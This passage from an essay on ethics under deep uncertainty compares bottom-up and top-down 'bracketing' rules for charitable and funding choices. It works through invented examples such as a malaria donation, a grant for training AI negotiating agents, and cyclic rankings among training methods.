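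Their charity numbers don't quite fit this definition. Future generations get 0.3 × −100 + 0.7 × 50 = 5 in expectation from the wish donation. They also get 5 from the malaria donation if the chance of depletion is 30%, and less if it is higher. The malaria donation is therefore determinately worse for them, so a donor who uses the definition has no reason to set future generations aside. Extending the range down to 20%, as the table does, fixes the example. The lower figure is easy to defend because a larger population might also speed up technological progress and so help save resources.

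| Whose welfare counts | Malaria donation | Wish donation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 | Malaria donation better |
| Child who wants the wish | 0 | 1 | Wish donation better |
| Both children | 10 | 1 | Malaria donation better |
| Future generations | −70 to 20 | 5 | Indeterminate |
| Everyone | −60 to 30 | 6 | Indeterminate |

### Bottom-up bracketing

Someone who uses **bottom-up bracketing** compares two acts for each location separately, sets aside the locations for which the comparison is indeterminate, and adds up the effects for the rest. Let I be the set of all locations and let D(a, b) = {i in I : the comparison of a and b is determinate for {i}}. Act a ranks above act b if a is better for D(a, b). If D(a, b) is empty, the rule gives no ranking.

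In the charity example, D contains the two children and leaves out future generations. The malaria donation is worth 10 to the children combined and the wish donation is worth 1, so the donor should make the malaria donation and save the child.

The rule can fail to rank two options even when some locations remain. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, so that any probability of heads from 0% to 100% is defensible. Option A gives Ann 1 if the coin lands heads, and option B gives Ben 1 if it lands tails. A is better for Ann and B is better for Ben, so both people stay in the calculation. But which option has the higher expected total depends on whether heads or tails is more likely, and that is unknown, so the rule does not rank them.

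### An option that is worse however the coin lands

The reverse can also happen, and it is the main problem for bottom-up bracketing. Kollin and colleagues show this with the payoffs used in the example below, which has invented people and the same coin.

| Option and result | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, heads | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, tails | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, heads | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
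| B, tails | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Option A is better for Ann by 1, whatever the coin's bias. If p is the probability of heads, Ben can expect 10p from A and 20(1 − p) from B, so A is better for him only if p is above two thirds. A is better for Cara only if p is below one third. The comparisons for Ben and Cara are both indeterminate, so bottom-up bracketing sets them aside and recommends A because it is better for Ann.

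However, B produces a total of 20 and A produces 11, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Bottom-up bracketing therefore violates **statewise dominance**, the principle that an option with a higher total in every possible state should rank higher. The violation is hard to excuse as caution about the unknown, because anyone who cares about the total knows before the toss that they will prefer B after it.

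The mistake comes from looking at Ben and Cara separately. Nobody can say which of them B would help, but together they always get 20 under B and 10 under A, so their combined gain of 10 from B is as certain as Ann's loss of 1.

Kollin and colleagues reject a simple fix, which is to compare totals first and use bottom-up bracketing only if the totals are indeterminate. This two-step method draws on work by the philosopher Anders Herlitz. Suppose option B also affects a fourth person, Dan, by anything from −100 to 100, however the coin lands. The totals are now indeterminate, so the method moves to its second step, sets aside Ben, Cara and Dan, and recommends A again. But B is still better by 9 for Ann, Ben and Cara together, and uncertainty about Dan is no reason to ignore that.

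### Top-down bracketing

**Top-down bracketing** avoids the problem by looking for non-empty groups of locations for which the comparison of two acts is determinate. Each such group is a **bracket-set**, and a bracket-set is **maximal** if no larger one contains it. Maximal bracket-sets can differ in size, and a single person can form one if adding anyone else would make the comparison indeterminate.

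Act a ranks above act b if a is at least as good as b on every maximal bracket-set for the two acts and better on at least one. The acts rank equally if they are equally good on every such set. If a is better on some sets and b is better on others, or if there are no such sets, the rule gives no ranking and the chooser may do either.

A donor could apply the rule in four steps:

1. Compare the totals for everyone. If the comparison is determinate, follow it and stop.
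2. Otherwise, find every group for which the comparison is determinate.
3. Discard each group that a larger determinate group contains.
4. Choose an act if all the remaining groups favour it, or if some do and the others are indifferent.

In the charity example, the bracket-sets are the child at risk of malaria, the child who wants the wish, and both children together. Only the set with both children is maximal, because adding future generations to any of these sets makes the comparison indeterminate. The malaria donation is better for the two children taken together, so top-down bracketing also supports it.

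The two rules disagree about Ann, Ben and Cara. The comparison is determinate for all three together, so they form the only maximal bracket-set, and top-down bracketing recommends B. Adding Dan to the example changes neither the maximal bracket-set nor the recommendation.

More generally, if the comparison of totals is determinate, the group of all locations is a bracket-set and contains every other bracket-set, so it is the only maximal one. Top-down bracketing therefore always agrees with a determinate comparison of totals. Kollin and colleagues prefer it because they want a rule that extends ordinary consequentialism to cases where it gives no verdict, without contradicting the verdicts it does give.

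Top-down bracketing has an awkward feature of its own, because it can favour one option for each of two groups and the other option for both groups together. Suppose a fourth person, Eve, gets 1 from option A and nothing from B, just as Ann does. One programme officer considers only Ann and Ben, and another considers only Cara and Eve. The rule favours A for each pair, because the comparisons for Ben and Cara are indeterminate and only the gains to Ann and Eve count. Their director considers all four people, finds that A is worth 12 and B is worth 20, and chooses B.

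Kollin and colleagues accept this result. Ben's and Cara's prospects give a strong reason for B only when considered together. A funder who uses the rule therefore can't divide the assessment among separate teams and count their recommendations. The teams have to share their estimates of who gains and who loses under which conditions.

### Do indeterminate effects still weigh?

The case of Ann, Ben and Cara also bears on a more general principle. **Strong Pareto** ranks an option higher if it is at least as good for every location and better for at least one. Few people dispute it. **Super-Strong Pareto** is more demanding:

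If a is better than b for at least one location and worse for none, then a ranks above b.

The two principles differ because "b is not better" includes indeterminate comparisons. Bottom-up bracketing always satisfies Super-Strong Pareto because, once the chooser sets aside the indeterminate locations, a is better than or equal to b at each of the others. Top-down bracketing can violate it. In one case, it ranks option B above option A even though A is better for Ann and B is not determinately better for anyone. Kollin and colleagues present this case as a new counterexample to Super-Strong Pareto.

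The philosopher Brian Hedden raises a different objection to Super-Strong Pareto that also threatens top-down bracketing. He argues that when it is indeterminate which of two options is better for one person, the reasons on either side do not balance exactly, so a benefit to someone else need not decide between the options.

In the charity example, the malaria donation changes the welfare of future generations by between −75 and 15 compared with the wish donation. Adding the children's net gain of 9 shifts this range to between −66 and 24. The range still includes both losses and gains, for the same reason that a mild sweetener did not settle the funder's choice about the research grant. On Hedden's view, the indeterminate effects still count, and the gain of 9 is too small to settle which donation is better.

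Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because there is more than one model of how reasons weigh. On bottom-up bracketing, a location with an indeterminate comparison gives no reason for either act, so it adds nothing to weigh. They cite Katie Steele, who reached a similar conclusion about a related argument, though she said it holds only if there is no more compelling principle. They also admit that rebutting Hedden doesn't show that bracketing is correct. Their positive argument is that top-down bracketing agrees with common sense in cases of cluelessness.

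The reply works better for the rule they reject than for the one they favour. Someone who uses top-down bracketing can't claim that Ben and Cara give no reasons, because together they outweigh Ann. That person has to hold that indeterminate effects count only when they combine into something determinate. This position is consistent, but its main support is that it gives attractive verdicts, so people who don't share the intuition about the malaria donation have little reason to accept it.

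### A defence of judging each person first

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), an entry in the competition for critiques, defends the rule that Kollin and colleagues reject. It argues that if altruistic reasons come from individual people, we should first ask which option each person's whole prospect supports, then add up the answers. Ann would object to option B. Given what anyone knows about the coin, neither Ben nor Cara has grounds to object to A, so the only complaint is Ann's about B.

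The essay supports this with a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which there is one person at every whole-number level of welfare, from minus infinity to plus infinity. Everyone then becomes 100 units better off. There is still one person at every level, so a list of welfare levels without names is unchanged, but the change is plainly an improvement. Impartial Partially concludes that person-by-person comparisons contain information that an anonymous list loses.

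That seems right, but it doesn't count against top-down bracketing, which also keeps track of who gets what. Top-down bracketing adds up the gains and losses at each location, and with a finite population it would always favour an improvement for everyone. Impartial Partially grants that infinite cases alone don't establish bottom-up bracketing.

The appeal to complaints is also weaker than it looks. Suppose Ben and Cara agree before the toss to split equally whatever they receive. Each then gets 5 from option A and 10 from option B, whatever the coin's bias, so both now object to A. Their agreement does not change how much the options produce or what anyone knows about the coin, so it is hard to see why it should switch an impartial altruist's choice from A to B.

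Even so, the disagreement is not settled. Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the original paper and judged the competition, called the case for bottom-up bracketing "very well-argued and compelling", though he wanted to know how it would treat people who exist only if the chooser picks a particular option. Impartial Partially also raises the questions of why a maximal bracket-set should be one that no other contains, rather than the one with the most members, and why a set with one person in it should be able to block a set with nearly everyone. Kollin and colleagues allow other ways of combining the sets, as long as they preserve the rankings that top-down bracketing already gives. When a small set blocks a large one, the chooser is left without a recommendation, which is a less serious fault than recommending an option that is worse in every state.

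### The testing grant

The two rules can lead to opposite choices about AI conflict work. In the following illustration, the numbers are invented and each value is the change compared with doing nothing.

The people who use today's negotiating agents gain 3 from the testing grant. The same agents negotiate trade between two rival countries, where none of these users live. Agents that avoid price wars also keep prices higher, which leaves the two populations worse off by 4 in total. The training may also shift bargaining power between the countries, but the funder doesn't know in which direction. The first population therefore gains t and the second gains −4 − t, where any value of t from −10 to 12 is defensible. The effect on the far future could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, independently of t.

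| Whose welfare counts | Effect of the testing grant | Comparison with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 3 | Grant better |
| First population | −10 to 12 | Indeterminate |
| Second population | −16 to 6 | Indeterminate |
| Both populations | −4 | Grant worse |
| Users and first population | −7 to 15 | Indeterminate |
| Users and second population | −13 to 9 | Indeterminate |
| Users and both populations | −1 | Grant worse |
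| Far future | −1,000 to 1,000 | Indeterminate |
| Everyone | −1,001 to 999 | Indeterminate |

Under bottom-up bracketing, only the users remain. They gain 3, so the funder should make the grant. Under top-down bracketing, the users and both populations form the only maximal bracket-set. Their total is 3 + t + (−4 − t) = −1 for every value of t, so the funder should not make the grant.

Top-down bracketing has the better case here. The funder knows that the two populations together will lose 4 and is unsure only about who will bear the loss. A rule that counts the users' gain but ignores this loss leaves out an effect that the funder can assess.

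The result assumes that the change in the far future is independent of t. If that change were always 5 − t, the first population and the far future would together gain exactly 5. Adding the users would bring the total gain to 8 and form a second maximal bracket-set in favour of the grant. Top-down bracketing would then give no ranking. A funder therefore needs to consider both how uncertain each effect is and whether the uncertain effects depend on each other.

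The verdict also depends on the size of the combined loss, as the next table shows. The other numbers are the same as in the original example.

| Combined loss of the two populations | Users and both populations | Top-down bracketing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | Do nothing |
| 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 | No ranking |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | Make the grant |

In the middle row, the users form one maximal bracket-set and the two populations form another. The effects on the users favour the grant and the effects on the populations count against it, so the funder may make the grant or decline it. Bottom-up bracketing recommends the grant in all three rows. For someone who uses the top-down rule, the most useful research would be a better estimate of the two populations' total loss, and finding out how they share it would matter less.

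### Bracketing and expected value

Neither rule estimates which act has the better total consequences. With all effects included, the testing grant could still be worth anything from −1,001 to 999. A funder who declines it because of top-down bracketing has no more reason than before to expect that doing nothing will turn out better overall. Kollin and colleagues present bracketing as an alternative to orthodox consequentialism. They suggest reading "a ranks above b" to mean that someone who has to choose between a and b should choose a, not necessarily that a is better. With more than two options, such a claim is only provisional, partly because the rankings can form a cycle.

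This makes bracketing different from a rule of thumb. A doctor may follow a checklist because it usually leads to the same treatment as a longer analysis would. Nobody can defend bracketing that way, because the full analysis of the testing grant favours neither option. If it did favour one, the funder should follow it. For example, if new evidence showed that the grant would improve the far future by at least 10, the total for everyone would be at least 9, and top-down bracketing would favour the grant despite the losses in the two countries.

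People who accept bracketing can still disagree about how much force its recommendations have. DiGiovanni has doubted that the reason to save a life is as urgent when the other effects are indeterminate as it would be if they cancelled out. He cares about those effects and thinks they give reasons on both sides that he can't weigh. Impartial Partially answers with a case of ordinary uncertainty. An act saves one life and has an even chance of greatly helping or greatly harming an enormous number of people. The long-run effects cancel in expectation, so expected value favours saving the life, even though the act will in fact cause a vast benefit or a vast harm. The essay argues that if the reason to save the life keeps its full force here, it should also keep it when the long-run effects are indeterminate.

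The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a person with well-supported even odds knows that the expected long-run effect is zero, whereas a person with indeterminate odds doesn't. On some defensible distributions, the expected harm is far greater than the value of one life. DiGiovanni's doubt concerns this difference. The difference matters most when bracketing competes with other considerations, such as a promise to a grantee, because the funder then has to decide how much a bracketed reason should count.

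Bracketing can count indirect effects as well as direct ones. The higher prices in the two countries are a side effect of training the agents to escalate less, but top-down bracketing includes them because their total is determinate. A direct effect can drop out if it is unclear whether it helps or harms. Effects in the distant future can count too. If a buried container of poison were certain to contaminate a village well in a hundred years, and removing it had no other effect on the village, bracketing would count the harm that the removal prevented there.

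Finally, a funder can't avoid the problem of unlisted possibilities by concentrating on today's users. Suppose unlisted effects could change the users' gain by up to 0.5 in either direction, independently of everything else. The users would still gain at least 2.5, and both rules would give the same advice as before. But if unlisted effects could change the gain by up to 5, the users' total would range from −2 to 8. Bottom-up bracketing would have no locations left, so it would give no ranking. The two populations would still lose 4 between them, so top-down bracketing would exclude the users, whom the grant was meant to help, and still count against the grant.

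## Deciding how effects are grouped

Both bracketing rules compare options at separate locations of value, so neither can be applied until someone decides what the locations are. In the testing grant example, the locations were the users, two national populations and the far future. Those units were convenient, but a national population is hardly a basic object of moral concern. Kollin and colleagues leave open whether the locations are people, short episodes in people's lives or regions of space and time. They think regions may suit questions about the distant future better, because we often can't identify the individuals who will live then.

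### How regrouping changes the verdict

The testing grant benefited its users by 3 and harmed the two populations by 4 in total, though nobody knew how the harm would be split between them. Top-down bracketing therefore counted against it. If the funder instead treats the second population and the far future as a single location, perhaps labelled "everyone else", the effect on that location could be anything from −1,016 to 1,006. The funder can no longer add up the two populations without including the far future, so no group isolates the certain loss of 4. Every group that contains either population is indeterminate, so the users form the only maximal bracket-set and top-down bracketing now favours the grant.

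Bottom-up bracketing is just as sensitive, but to a different change in grouping. If the two populations are grouped as one location, their loss of 4 becomes determinate and outweighs the users' gain. The grant's effects are the same in every row of the table.

| Locations | Bottom-up bracketing | Top-down bracketing |
|---|---|---|
| Users; first population; second population; far future | Make the grant (+3) | Do nothing (−1) |
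| Users; both populations together; far future | Do nothing (−1) | Do nothing (−1) |
| Users; first population; second population with far future | Make the grant (+3) | Make the grant (+3) |

Regrouping people can't change top-down bracketing's verdict when the comparison of total effects is determinate, because everyone together counts as a group however the funder divides them. Regrouping matters only when that comparison is indeterminate, but those are the cases people want bracketing for.

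The last row favours the grant only because the funder has used locations too coarse to consider the two populations separately. That is a good reason to reject its grouping, since finer locations allow every group that coarser ones do, and more. But dividing the world as finely as possible doesn't solve the problem, because some of the new groups may favour opposite options.

### Persons

An altruist wants people's lives to go well, so persons are the obvious locations. But almost any act changes which people come to exist, as in Greaves's example of helping an old lady across the road. Jesse Clifton argues that each act then has its own happy beneficiaries, whose welfare favors opposite choices.

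Suppose a town's residents in a hundred years will be group G if the funder makes the testing grant, and a different group, N, if the funder does nothing. Each group's lives would have a total value between 80 and 120, and the two totals vary independently. The example leaves out the two national populations and gives not existing a value of 0.

| Whose welfare counts | Effect of the testing grant |
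|---|---|
| Users | 3 |
| Group G | 80 to 120 |
| Group N | −120 to −80 |
| Users and group G | 83 to 123 |
| Users and group N | −117 to −77 |
| Groups G and N | −40 to 40 |
| Everyone | −37 to 43 |

There are two maximal bracket-sets. The set containing the users and group G favours the grant, while the set containing the users and group N counts against it, so top-down bracketing gives no ranking. Bottom-up bracketing also gives no ranking, because all three locations are determinate and stay in the calculation, and their total runs from −37 to 43.

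The funder could deny that people who never exist have a welfare level. Mogensen finds it incredible that they do, and Kollin and colleagues cite economists who consider a person's prospects meaningless unless the person is alive in every possible state. Groups G and N would then no longer count, and the users' gain would decide the choice. But this denial would also remove any reason not to create someone whose life would be nothing but misery, which few altruists would accept.

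### Moments instead of whole lives

A whole life may also be too large a unit. The testing grant saves a user from a billing dispute this year, but it also changes whom that user meets and what they do next. If the funder is clueless about the effect on the rest of the user's life, bracketing by whole lives excludes even the users from the comparison.

Kollin and colleagues therefore suggest using episodes short enough that a chooser can set aside one part of a life and keep another. An example from Toby Crisford, who took part in the 2026 competition discussions, shows how much this matters. Someone can eat a tasty snack, but this leaves broken glass in the ground that will injure a stranger in a hundred years. Eating the snack also changes the risk of a lasting dictatorship after the eater's death, in an unknown direction.

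With invented numbers, the snack is worth 1, the injury is worth −20, and the dictatorship could change the rest of the stranger's life by anything from −500 to 500. If whole lives are the locations, the total effect on the stranger ranges from −520 to 480, so both rules set the stranger aside and recommend eating the snack. If moments are the locations, both rules set aside only the rest of the stranger's life. The injury still counts as a definite loss of 20, so they recommend leaving the snack alone. Crisford objected that a rule that requires eating the snack clashes with the intuition that made bracketing attractive, and the objection looks right when whole lives are the locations.

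Moments handle this case better. In comments that Aldred and Tremlett published with the competition results, DiGiovanni considers moments a more plausible source of altruistic reasons than whole persons, but he doubts that either version will give much guidance. If a person will exist only if the funder makes the grant, the same is true of every moment in that person's life. The conflict between groups G and N therefore recurs between groups of moments.

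### Regions of space and time

The conflict disappears if the locations are regions. The town in a hundred years is one region, whoever lives there. The grant changes the value in that region by between −40 and 40, so the comparison there is indeterminate and the region drops out. That leaves the users, and both rules favour the grant by 3.

Grouping effects by region helps only as long as nobody knows which region will gain. Suppose an agreement between states predictably moves a prosperous industry from one country to another, and the gain and the loss are each between 80 and 120. The effects in one region then count for the agreement, those in the other count against it, and the combined effect is indeterminate, as it was for groups G and N.

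A deeper problem is that regions don't seem to matter morally. An event is good or bad for a region of space and time only in the sense that it is good or bad for whoever is there. Clifton acknowledges this and describes an uncomfortable trade-off. Grouping effects by person is well motivated but gives little guidance, while grouping them by region gives the guidance people expect but lacks a moral rationale. He is open to the idea that regions are the best available option.

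Clifton finds some support in infinite ethics, which compares worlds that contain infinitely many people. Total welfare can't be used to rank these worlds, because adding one happy person to an infinite total leaves it infinite. Under many theories, one world is instead better than another if it is better at every location. Clifton cites Amanda Askell and Hayden Wilkinson, who found that such theories leave far more worlds incomparable when the locations are persons than when they are regions. Wilkinson took this as a reason to use regions, but Askell kept persons and accepted the incomparability.

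Impartial Partially, which also favours grouping effects by person, disputes one of Wilkinson's cases. People stand in an endless line, and the choice is between letting every second person die and letting every fifth person die. Wilkinson considers the first option worse because its deaths are denser along the line. Out of every ten people, one dies either way, four die only under the first option and one dies only under the second. But because the line is endless, each person who dies only under the first option can be paired with a different person who dies only under the second. The essay concludes that there is no net reason to save either set.

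A small change to the case gives an argument for the person-centred view. Suppose the same individuals would die under each option as before, but everyone first changes places in the line. They could arrange themselves so that the deaths are denser under the second option, although nobody's fate has changed. It would be strange if this reversed which option is worse. The parallel with infinite ethics therefore gives only weak support for grouping effects by region. The support is weaker still because Kollin and colleagues' rules assume finitely many locations, where simple head counts still work.

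### Counterparts

A third approach keeps people as the locations but links different people across possible futures. The philosopher Christopher Meacham defines a counterpart relation that matches people by their role in moral reasoning rather than by similarity. If each member of group G has a counterpart in group N, each pair forms one location. When it is unclear which person in a pair would have the better life, that location is left out of the comparison, much as the town was.

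The result can depend on who is matched with whom. Suppose Ada and Amir will exist only if the funder chooses option A, and Bella and Boris only if the funder chooses option B. Ada's life would be worth 5 to 9, Amir's 2 to 4, Bella's 5 to 10 and Boris's exactly 1. These values are independent of each other.

| Matching | First pair, A minus B | Second pair, A minus B | Top-down bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|
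| Ada with Bella, Amir with Boris | −5 to 4 | 1 to 3 | Option A |
| Ada with Boris, Amir with Bella | 4 to 8 | −8 to −1 | No ranking |

The total difference runs from −4 to 7 under both matchings, so someone who uses counterparts needs a reason to choose one matching over the other. In the competition discussions, Michael St Jules proposed looking for common causes. Alice today is the same person as Alice last year partly because the same brain and genes produced her memories and dispositions both times. Two possible puppies from the same breeder also share causes, although fewer, so it may make sense to match them with each other before matching either with a stranger's child.

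The proposal makes the choice of counterparts less arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why Ada's happiness should stand in for Bella's. Impartial Partially rules out invented counterparts for anyone concerned with particular people. Clifton also sees a tension between counterparts and the person-centred view. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live, whoever they are, will find the substitution easier to accept.

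### When bracket-sets conflict

Conflicts can also arise between individuals who exist regardless of what the chooser does. Clifton gives the example of a campaign to reduce consumption of animal products, which spares farmed animals a great deal of suffering. But farming also takes land from wild animals, so if their lives contain more suffering than happiness, shrinking the farming industry could increase suffering in the wild.

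Suppose the gain for farmed animals is between 10 and 100 and the loss for wild animals is between 5 and 200. The net effect is therefore between −190 and 95. One maximal bracket-set contains the farmed animals and favours the campaign, while another contains the wild animals and counts against it, so top-down bracketing does not determine whether to run the campaign. Clifton offers this as an illustration and does not claim that it accurately describes any real campaign.

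Work on AI conflict can have the same structure. Suppose two powerful states let AI systems negotiate over a river that also supplies a weaker country downstream. Research that improves the systems' bargaining helps the two states avoid a damaging dispute, but it also helps them agree to take more of the water. Together, the two states gain between 6 and 20, and the country downstream loses between 8 and 14. If these effects are independent, the three countries together could lose up to 8 or gain up to 12. The two states form the core of a bracket-set in favour of the research, and the country downstream forms the core of one against it.

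The conflict depends on treating the two effects as independent. But the states may gain exactly what the country downstream loses, plus the 2 they save by not fighting. Their gain is then between 10 and 16, and the three countries together gain exactly 2 however much water is transferred. All three then belong to one bracket-set, which favours the research. This result may be hard to accept, since the weaker country downstream still loses at least 8, but it follows from adding up welfare impartially.

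A funder could look for such conflicts as follows:

1. List everyone whose gain or loss has a clear direction, and ask specifically about people outside the negotiation.
2. Start with the clearest winners and add other locations for as long as the comparison remains determinate.
3. Do the same from the clearest losers.
4. Compare the two results. If they are different groups that favour opposite options, top-down bracketing gives no ranking.

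An assessor should try adding several locations at once. In the original testing grant example, a funder who added the two populations only one at a time would miss the combined group that reverses the advice. Four locations form only 15 groups to check, but ten form 1,023, so a larger assessment needs a computer or a good idea of which uncertain effects offset one another.

The funder should also avoid grouping the two sides of the conflict together by treating the whole river basin as one location. The basin's total would be indeterminate, so it would be left out of the decision. A certain benefit of 1 to some users elsewhere would then be enough to recommend the research, even though the downstream country is certain to lose at least 8.

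### Is the grouping arbitrary?

DiGiovanni raised the general objection in 2025, against an informal version of bracketing. A donor may be confident that a malaria donation saves lives and clueless about all its other effects, which supports donating. But the donor could equally be confident that the donation makes an enormous, happy future less likely in one particular way, such as by raising the risk of extinction, and clueless about everything else. That supports keeping the money. Unless there is a reason to favor one way of grouping the effects, the donor can reach either conclusion.

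The formal rules partly answer this objection. They divide effects by location, meaning who or what receives them, not by the route through which they arrive. The donor must therefore add up the effects that reach a location by every route before deciding whether to set it aside. The donor can't, for example, count one way an intervention might cause extinction and ignore ways it might prevent it. Top-down bracketing also requires considering every group, so the donor can't pick a convenient one. The objection still applies to the choice of locations.

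Impartial Partially answers that if altruistic reasons come from persons, the grouping is settled before anyone knows which option it will favour. Aldred and Tremlett report that this defence shared second place in the competition. Mogensen's comment on it shows, however, that appealing to persons doesn't completely settle the grouping.

His comment concerns the case of Ann, Ben and Cara, in which bottom-up bracketing chose the option with the lower total. Option B gives 20 to either Ben or Cara, depending on how a coin lands, and nobody can say which. Mogensen proposes the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get the 20. Option A is then certain to be worse for Twiggy. To complete the example, call the other one of the pair "Oakley":

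| | Option A | Option B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Twiggy | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Oakley | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the names changed, all three comparisons are determinate and add up to −9, so the recommendation from bottom-up bracketing switches to option B.

A defender could reply that "Twiggy" is only a description, which fits Ben if the coin lands one way and Cara if it lands the other. This would be a good reply if the view could do without such descriptions. But an unborn chicken identified by its exact genes has almost no chance of existing, and *Impartial Partially* considers identifying future farm animals as "the chickens who will suffer if we do this" instead. Someone who accepts that description needs a reason to reject "whoever would get the 20".

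The judges also asked about people who don't exist yet. In a case from the resulting discussion, option A saves Mel from malaria, which is worth 5 to her, but it may also create Alice, whose life would be worth −10. Any probability from 0 to 1 that Alice will exist is defensible. Option A is either worse for Alice or no different, so she stays in the calculation, and the total ranges from −5 to 5. Impartial Partially accepts that the options are therefore unranked and thinks this is correct, because Mel and Alice have opposing claims of unclear relative strength. If Alice might instead turn out to be happy, she has no settled objection, and Mel's gain favours option A.

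The second half of this answer exposes a weakness in both rules. If the effect on Alice ranges from −10 to 0, it blocks a recommendation. If it ranges from −10 to 1, both rules ignore it and choose option A. Her worst case is the same, but a slight chance of mild happiness means her possible harm no longer counts. Choosing between persons and regions as the locations would not fix this, because both rules set aside every location where the effect is indeterminate, however lopsided its range.

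In the same discussion, Impartial Partially narrowed the claim that bottom-up bracketing preserves guidance. It now claims that the rule gives verdicts where altruistic guidance plausibly exists and none elsewhere. DiGiovanni agreed that a lack of verdicts doesn't show that a moral theory is wrong. That is fair, but the best-motivated version of bracketing may then give a funder no more guidance than maximality did.

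### Checking why an effect is unknown

Another competition entry proposes an "epistemic audit" before any bracketing takes place. The audit separates effects that remain unclear after careful investigation from effects that are unclear because nobody funded the research or wanted the answer. A chooser could set aside only the first kind. The entry's example is the welfare of crabs, lobsters and their relatives. Researchers have studied how to stun the animals before slaughter, but have paid much less attention to how companies store and transport them alive. A funder therefore could not set aside storage and transport as unknowable, because the uncertainty comes from a lack of research funding.

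This matters more for bracketing than for ordinary expected value, because under bracketing people can benefit from leaving effects unmeasured. Suppose nobody has measured how the testing grant would affect prices in the two rival countries, so the combined change for their populations could be anything from −10 to 4. Bracketing then leaves those populations out, and the users' gain of 3 favours the grant. A study that found a combined loss of 4 would reverse the recommendation. A company that profits from the higher prices would therefore have a reason not to commission the study.

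The proposal is less helpful when the decision can't wait. An effect that has gone unstudied for bad reasons is just as indeterminate today as one that nobody could study, and forbidding funders to set it aside doesn't give them a number to use. The audit is therefore best treated as a condition for relying on the result. A funder who has skipped an affordable price study should not claim that bracketing supports the grant. The same objection doesn't apply to the grant's effects in a thousand years, because a study probably couldn't settle their direction.

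### A workable grouping

For the testing grant, a mixed grouping seems easier to defend than grouping by persons or regions alone. The funder could group effects by episodes in the lives of people who exist under every option, and by region for people whose existence depends on the choice. This keeps the country downstream separate from the states that take its water, because its people would suffer an identifiable loss. It merges groups G and N, where one set of people would replace another and nobody would exist to bear the loss. Under this grouping, the funder would still include the known loss to the two trading populations and exclude the far future, and top-down bracketing would still count against the testing grant in its original form.

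The mixture depends on the contestable view that replacing one happy person with another is less serious than harming someone who exists anyway. Anyone who rejects that view and uses persons as the locations throughout will get no ranking. A funder should therefore fix the locations before calculating anything, repeat the calculation with the other defensible groupings, and say which groupings the recommendation depends on. The grouping that put the second population together with the far future would fail at the first step, because it only hides a loss the funder already knows about.

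## Choosing over time: cycles, research and waiting

The bracketing rules compare two options at a time, but funders often choose among several, and they make one decision after another. A funder can replace this year's training method with a better one next year, wait for evidence, or pay someone to gather it. Both rules have problems with such choices because they can set aside different effects in different comparisons.

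### A ranking that goes in a circle

Kollin and colleagues give a case with three options and two beneficiaries. The numbers below are theirs, but the story is invented. A funder can pay for one of three methods of training AI agents that negotiate with suppliers. The effect on the suppliers depends on whether the suppliers' own agents turn out to be cautious or aggressive, and any probability from 0% to 100% is defensible for either outcome.

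| Training method | Users | Suppliers, if their agents are cautious | Suppliers, if their agents are aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The next table compares the methods in pairs.

| Comparison | Users | Suppliers | Both groups | Bracketing favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 1 | −18 to 8 | −17 to 9 | A |
| B minus C | 1 | −18 to 10 | −17 to 11 | B |
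| C minus A | −2 | 8 to 10 | 6 to 8 | C |

The funder can't tell whether A or B is better for the suppliers, so bracketing ignores them and favours A, which is better for the users by 1. It favours B over C for the same reason. But the suppliers do at least 8 better with C than with A no matter how their agents behave, so bracketing counts them in that comparison, and their gain outweighs the users' loss of 2. Both bottom-up and top-down bracketing therefore produce a cycle, with A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A.

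The philosopher John Broome argues that the meaning of "better than" rules out cycles. Kollin and colleagues avoid this objection by treating their rankings as advice about what to choose. They also see a resemblance to Larry Temkin's view that what matters about an option can depend on what it is compared with. A funder could rule out such cycles by using bracketing only when the same groups drop out of every comparison. Kollin and colleagues don't adopt this restriction because it may seem ad hoc and the rules would give guidance in far fewer cases.

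### Choosing once from three options

If the funder has to pick one of the three methods today, maximality is no help when applied to this ranking, because every method ranks below another. Kollin and colleagues suggest a rule that the political scientist Nicholas Miller developed for majority voting, where cycles are a familiar problem:

Option x covers option y if x ranks above y and above everything that y ranks above. An option is permissible if no other option covers it.

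A ranks above B but doesn't cover it, because B ranks above C and A does not. Nothing covers A or C either, so all three methods are permissible. The rule can still exclude a bad method. Suppose A− is a version of A that is worse by 0.1 for both users and suppliers. A covers A− because it ranks above both A− and B, the only method that A− ranks above. Johanna Thoma, among others, has also pointed out that people with cyclic preferences can still choose.

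The rule has a serious flaw in this example, because it lets the funder choose A even though C has a higher total in every state. Method A produces a total of 4 if the suppliers' agents are cautious and 12 if they are aggressive, while C produces 10 and 20. Kollin and colleagues rejected bottom-up bracketing for a similar fault. The funder can avoid the problem by first removing any option whose total is lower than another's on every distribution. That removes A, and B then beats C because B is better for the users. The rule that Kollin and colleagues propose for sequences of choices includes a similar step.

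### A series of trades that loses value

Cycles are more worrying when choices come one after another, because someone could exploit them. In a value pump, a series of choices that each look reasonable leaves people worse off than they could have been at no cost. Kollin and colleagues discuss one from Gustafsson's work. In the story of the training methods, the funder starts with a contract for method A and receives up to three offers:

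1. On Monday, the funder can swap A for A−, which ends the negotiations.
2. On Tuesday, a funder who still has A can swap it for B, which also ends them.
3. On Wednesday, a funder who still has A can swap it for C or keep it.

A careful funder might work backwards from Wednesday, when it would take C because C ranks above A. Tuesday's choice is therefore between B and C, and the funder would take B. Monday's choice is then between A− and B. The users do 0.9 better with A−, and the funder leaves the suppliers out of the comparison because nobody can say which option is better for them. The funder therefore takes A−, although declining every offer would have kept A, which is better than A− for everyone.

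Working backwards relies on **separability**, the principle that people should judge each choice only by what can still happen. Resolute choosers reject this principle and instead pick a whole plan at the start and stick to it. A resolute chooser who follows the covering rule can end with A, B or C, but never with A−. However, a funder who had resolved to keep A would have to refuse C on Wednesday, even though C's total is at least 6 higher. Kollin and colleagues see no good reason for someone who cares about consequences to do that.

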